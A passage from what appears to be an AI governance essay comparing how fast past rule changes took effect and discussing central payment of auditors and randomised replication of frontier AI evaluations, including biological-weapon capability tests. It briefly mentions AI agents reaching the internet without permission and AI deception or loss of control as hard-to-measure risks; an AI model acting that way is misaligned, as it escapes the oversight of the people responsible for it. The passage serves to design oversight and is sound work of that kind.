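| Rule change | Interval | Days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trading halts | Crash to approval | 35 | 1.2 times |
| Ozone adjustments of 1995 | Vote to effect | 242 | 4 times |
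| Improved trading halts | Crash to approval | 756 | 74 times |
| Kigali Amendment in Canada | Adoption to effect | 808 | 100 times |
| Grid standard PRC-030-1 | First draft to effect | 905 | 170 times |

The two fastest changes used an existing power to adjust something measurable. For AI, this supports creating the legal power early and using it first where measurement is easiest, such as on whether agents have reached the internet without permission. These cases offer much less evidence about rules on deception or loss of control, because researchers don't have an agreed way to measure either.

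The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence for paying auditors centrally, but a frontier AI developer is harder to check than a textile plant. A second engineer can check a chimney reading with the same equipment, but AI evaluators may reasonably disagree about what a test shows. An evaluator also needs weeks to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to get to know a client, which would suit frontier AI.

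Governments couldn't easily run the same experiment with a dozen developers, because one unusual company could decide the result. They could instead randomise which tests a second team repeats. If the team repeated 20% of the tests, it would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten false results, but only a 20% chance of repeating a single false one. A false result on whether a model can help make a biological weapon could do far more harm than one false reading did in Gujarat, so a second team should repeat every test of that kind.
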